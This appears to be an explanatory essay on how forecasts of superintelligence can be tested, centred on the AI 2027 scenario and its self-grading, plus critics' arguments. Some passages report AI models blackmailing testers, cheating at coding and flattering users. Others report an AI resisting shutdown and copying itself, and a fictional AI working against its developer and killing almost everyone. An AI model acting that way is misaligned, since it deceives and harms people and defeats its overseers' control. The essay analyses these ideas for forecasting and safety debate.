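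Even if all five answers were yes, much of science would remain untested. People choose the problems in the first four questions, so those questions don't test whether the system can identify problems worth studying. The fifth partly does, but a concept the system introduced in 2030 would hardly have time to reach 50 research groups by December. A ten-year trial of whether a drug prevents heart disease couldn't finish by the deadline either, and none of the contests involves fieldwork, such as digging up fossils or following a herd of elephants.

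Five noes wouldn't settle the matter either, because a company might have a system that would pass everything but keep it secret.

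## Scenarios as forecasts, and how earlier ones turned out

Some forecasters write scenarios instead of defining superintelligence or listing tests for it. A scenario describes, period by period, how AI might get from its present state to superintelligence. Its author has to say what the system can do, how a company builds it and what happens next. This gives readers many small predictions to check before they can check the one about superintelligence.

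### How five authors wrote AI 2027

The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led a team that included the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander, who made the text more readable. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and repeated the process. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the choices of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people.

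The story follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that can do AI research:

| Date in the story | System | What it can do | Progress in algorithms, compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Knows more facts than anyone and solves well-specified coding problems very quickly, but is bad at simple long tasks such as an unfamiliar video game | 1.5 times as fast |
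| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost matches the top experts at running experiments, but chooses what to study only as well as a below-average OpenBrain scientist | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Does the work of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each at 30 times human speed | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Each copy is better at AI research than any person, and 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human speed | 50 times |
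| November 2027 | Agent-5 | In AI research, is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above a typical OpenBrain scientist | Not given |

Agent-5 becomes the story's superintelligence. Its 400,000 copies share a memory, and it can quickly teach itself to beat top experts in fields where it had no training. By mid-2028 it is far beyond human geniuses in every field, although people briefly stay ahead in some niche skills because it has only a few months' experience in most professions. By the end of that year, the factories it manages make a million robots a month. Agent-5 is therefore a general model, a large group of copies and a continual learner.

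The AI Futures Project's story splits in October 2027, after researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against its developer, OpenBrain. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, whose successors kill almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, people remain in control.

### Trend lines and guesses

For 2025 and 2026, the team mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. Its forecast of a superhuman coder in March 2027 also starts from a trend in METR's time horizons, which had doubled every seven months until 2024 and about every four months after that. If the trend kept speeding up, AI could by March 2027 achieve 80 per cent reliability on software tasks that take a skilled person years. But nobody knows what time horizon a superhuman coder needs, so the team had to guess.

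Beyond that point, the team estimated how long human researchers alone would take to get from one milestone to the next, then how much AI would speed them up. If a step would take people four years and AI made the work ten times as fast, the step would take about five months. Neither estimate comes from a trend line. In the story, getting from research engineer to superintelligence takes a year. The team thought this could plausibly go five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

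The passages about the systems' goals rest on judgement alone. The AI Futures Project compares guessing such a system's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. In *AI 2027*'s notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland also call it quite plausible that Agent-4 would care somewhat about people, which could change the ending.

AI 2027 was more careful about persuasion. Agent-5 wins over officials through ordinary lobbying and good advice, and AI 2027 argues that the plot would still work if Agent-5 were no more persuasive than a typical corporate lobbyist. A reader who doubts that a machine could talk people into whatever it wanted can still accept this part.

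The forecast that the robot economy would double in size about once a year is less well supported. It is based on a calculation that Tesla's Shanghai factory makes 750,000 cars a year, each weighing about two tonnes, which together probably weigh more than the factory itself. But the factory buys steel, chips and machine tools from outside. A fairer comparison would include the mines, mills and chip plants that supply it, which would make the doubling time longer.

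The year in the title of AI 2027 is easy to misread. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the scenario shows "something like our mode", the most likely year, and that their median dates were later. A year with a probability of only 15 per cent can be the most likely if every other year has a lower probability.

### About two-thirds of the predicted pace

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo marked their own work in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They scored 15 numerical predictions by pace, so that 1 means reality moved as fast as the story and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall figure was about 0.65. These are some of the items, with one prediction at the end that they judged in words:

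| Quantity | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85 per cent by mid-2025 | 74.5 per cent |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| METR's 80 per cent time horizon | A central run of the team's own model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
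| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Some of these scores depend on choices the graders made. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first. This lowered their overall score, since a plain average of the 15 would have been 0.75. They raised their score on time horizons by not grading against the graph they had originally published, which contained an error. Measured against that graph, which is what readers saw in April 2025, the pace was only 0.66.

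The score for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, was low mostly because AI Futures Project corrected its starting estimate, according to a team member's comment on the blog Second Thoughts. After the scenario came out, METR published a controlled trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they used early-2025 AI tools. AI Futures Project then lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025, so its estimate for late 2025 ended up roughly where it had originally put the start of the year. The low score is therefore poor evidence that uplift grew slowly, but it does show that the team overestimated uplift at the time it published the scenario, which is usually easier to judge than future uplift.

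Several claims resisted scoring altogether:

- Some were already true in April 2025, such as the description of how companies train chatbots to follow written rules.
- Outsiders can't see the size of the largest training runs. The graders' best guess is that no company had substantially exceeded GPT-4.5's, with very wide uncertainty.
- The scenario predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, unless users provoked them. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because users prompted it, and the graders couldn't decide whether this counted.
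- A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* points out that nobody can grade the claim that a model is "aligned" until something goes wrong.

In the story, takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At the overall score of 0.65 times the story's pace, it would begin after 32 months and end after 51, which is late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected spending on computing and staff to grow more slowly later on, so they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

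This calculation uses the pace of 2025 to predict a period when AI is supposed to be doing the research. Revenue and test scores from 2025 are weak evidence of how fast progress would be then. If the self-improvement loop turned out weaker than the team thinks, the takeoff might not happen, even if every earlier figure had been on schedule.

The scenario predicts that at the end of 2026 the leading company will have $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion, and that AI research will go 1.9 times as fast as it would without AI. The Second Thoughts comment reports that revenue had risen further above the scenario's figures since the grading. A central run of the team's model also gives an 80 per cent time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours. That is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its measurements, so this prediction may be impossible to score.

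### The story from 2021

AI 2027 got much of its attention because of an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", which Kokotajlo published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He also wrote that one year by year. Collier (2026) reviewed the earlier scenario with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Training runs costing over $100 million, and revenue to match, by 2023 | Right |
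| A US–China fight over chips in 2024 | Right, but it came in 2022 |
| By 2025, interest shifts from bigger models to running them longer, in "bureaucracies" of several agents | Right |
| The age of the AI assistant begins in 2026 | Right, in both their views |
| The chip shortage eases in 2024 | Wrong |
| AI propaganda splits the internet into separate liberal and conservative systems | Wrong, or at least far too strong |
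| Training on games such as Diplomacy produces the agents of 2025 | Wrong; developers used mathematics, coding and web research |

Kokotajlo's predictions were most accurate about what developers would try next. He says he kept asking what the obvious next step was with the technology he already had. For example, a model that predicts text can generate it, one that generates text can write notes to itself, and several such models can check one another's work. His predictions were less accurate when the outcome depended on politics, factories or money. He expected assistants to play video games with their users, for instance, but later realised that processing the images costs far too much for the little revenue it would bring in.

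Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* sums up the 2021 story with "He got it all right", then lists exceptions. For example, AI reached human level at Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than the story predicted. The record is impressive, and Steinhardt's predictions about AI skills have also held up well. But people remember a scenario from 2021 because it succeeded, and nobody has counted the ones that failed. A fair test would grade every scenario from that year.

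Kokotajlo sees a limit to what his record shows. The 2021 story involved a few changes in technology, from predicting text to generating it, then to reasoning step by step, then to agents. AI 2027 covers fewer years but adds large organisations of agents, continual learning, new kinds of network and an intelligence explosion. His success with the earlier steps is good evidence that he understands how developers build on language models, but much weaker evidence that he can forecast systems that design their own successors.

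### The price of detail

Every detail makes a story less likely to come true in full. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is:

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

If a scenario has ten independent steps, each 80 per cent likely, it is reasonable to expect each one, but the chance that all ten happen is only 11 per cent. If each step were 95 per cent likely, that chance would be 60 per cent. Readers easily miss this, because details make a story more vivid and so more believable.

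A story can still be mostly right. If the ten steps are independent, there is a 68 per cent chance that at least eight happen. Kokotajlo and Lifland hoped only that their scenario would "rhyme with reality", which is closer to being mostly right than to getting every step right.

Some errors in a scenario also matter more than others. In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, but OpenBrain could build superintelligence without the theft. If AI research turned out to depend on slow experiments that no amount of coding could shorten, however, everything in the scenario after March 2027 would happen later or not at all. A grader who only counts correct details would treat these two errors as equal. It would be better to first identify the steps that the conclusion depends on.

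### What a story adds to a probability

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland gives a reason to accept those odds. He says vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones let people work through a possibility in detail. Kokotajlo told Collier that scenarios complement ordinary forecasts and don't replace them. Writing out each step can reveal that a seemingly absurd future is coherent, or that a natural-seeming one has a gap nobody can fix.

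Writing a scenario can also raise new questions. While writing the 2021 story, Kokotajlo had to decide what chatbots would say when users asked them whether they had feelings. He predicted that companies would first train chatbots to deny it and later allow more interesting answers, and he now considers the prediction partly right.

Unlike a single probability, a scenario has milestones, so its author can notice early that events are running behind schedule. But the author may then only push back the dates, when the right response might be to abandon the scenario.

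Critics can make dated forecasts too. In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a sceptic predicts that by the end of 2027 "nothing particularly scary" will have happened and that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". These predictions have a date but no threshold for judging whether they came true. If an AI company reported doubling its research speed, people would disagree about whether that counted as "meaningfully self-improving".

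### Claims that nobody can refute in time

Some critics think that predictions about superintelligence can't be tested at all. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this criticism of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that present training methods would give a superintelligence strange goals and lead it to kill everyone. The three critics run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work.

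Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about today's models, not for evidence from a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. Yudkowsky and Soares cite models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated at coding or flattered users as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that people do all these things, so the examples fit a theory of human-like drives better. When models behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers trained them to seem friendly, so their friendliness proves little. Barnett and colleagues object that by this reasoning, you could suspect anyone who acts kindly, such as a colleague who brings in home-made biscuits, of hiding bad intentions.

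The objection is strong where a theory counts bad behaviour as support and good behaviour as no evidence either way. If misbehaviour makes the theory more likely, its absence must make the theory at least slightly less likely. But the biscuit comparison leaves out how little we know about what a trained network would do in circumstances unlike its training, whereas we know a great deal about why colleagues share food.

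Another reply is that a prediction can be true even if it is hard to test. One reader of Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum objects to counting only empirical evidence. Theory can sometimes rule things out in advance, as the limits from physics show, but those limits rest on premises that experiments have confirmed many times. No comparable theory exists for the goals of AI systems.

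A third reply is that the critics' own position is just as hard to test. If two theories make the same predictions for the next five years, those years can't refute either of them, whether the theory is that superintelligence will be harmless or that it will be disastrous. Events can favour one theory only to the extent that the predictions differ. Suppose one theory gives an event an 80 per cent chance and its rival gives it 70. If the event happens, someone who was undecided should now give the first theory a 53 per cent chance of being right. If ten such independent events all happen, the figure rises to 79 per cent. Small differences can therefore help settle a dispute, provided that both sides write down their numbers beforehand.

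Yudkowsky and Soares add that engineers get only one try, because a system strong enough to defeat humanity won't let them try again. Barnett and colleagues instead expect a long middle period in which developers find and correct problems. They compare the AI systems of that period to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't conquer the world. This disagreement is partly testable, because we can observe whether the middle period lasts for years or passes quickly. In AI 2027, it lasts a few months.

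### Doubts about the concept

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the idea of superintelligence itself. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that intelligence is not a single scale on which machines can surpass people, and that the important quality is power, the ability to change the world. In their view, people have always gained power from tools, and AI is another tool. They expect it to spread over decades, as electricity did, because hospitals, courts and factories change slowly.

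"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Machines can far surpass people at chess, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few practical tasks leave so much room above human ability. Forecasting contests already test the prediction about forecasting.

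AI 2027 responds to the objection about slow adoption with a scenario in which OpenBrain keeps its best systems in-house and uses them for its own research, so it doesn't have to wait for hospitals to adopt them. Slow adoption would then delay the economic effects but not superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about limited room for improvement is harder to answer, because even a much better AI researcher might run into limits on how well anyone can predict events or persuade people.

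### Twenty-two people look for a test

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to try to find the questions that divide them. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. Participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and proposing questions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the result.

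At the start, the worried group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.1 per cent. By the end, the participants understood one another better, but the medians had hardly changed, at 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent.

For each proposed question, the participants estimated how likely a catastrophe would be if the answer were yes and if it were no. The researchers used these estimates to calculate how much the answer should narrow the gap. One of the best questions that would resolve by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points.

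Most of the disagreement was therefore about what happens later. The groups' estimates of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years were much closer, at 40 per cent for the worried group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. The study was about catastrophe, and people who disagree about what superintelligence could do might find more useful questions. It also had only 22 participants, too few to show that no such questions exist.

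The same pattern appears among people who expect a great deal from AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that someone who thinks benchmarks measure little of what matters can expect rapid gains on them and still expect human-level AI to take a long time. It names this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, so a new benchmark record would not change either's view.

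### What can be checked, and when

| Claim | When someone can check it |
|---|---|
| A company will reach a stated revenue, or a model a stated score | On the date given |
| AI doubles the speed of AI research | Now, but mostly inside companies, with controlled trials |
| AI can't clearly beat trained people at forecasting elections | Now, through contests |
| Automated coding leads to superintelligence within about a year | Only after AI has taken over coding |
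| A system that behaves well in tests will do so when nobody can stop it | Only afterwards, unless researchers learn to read its goals from its network |
| A superintelligence could double a robot economy every year | Only once one exists |

Vague wording can make a forecast hard to judge. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be "smarter than any single human" within a year. The review *2025 in AI predictions* rates this as mostly false but adds that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to judge.

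AI 2027's most important claim is about what happens after coding is automated. In their February grading, Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.
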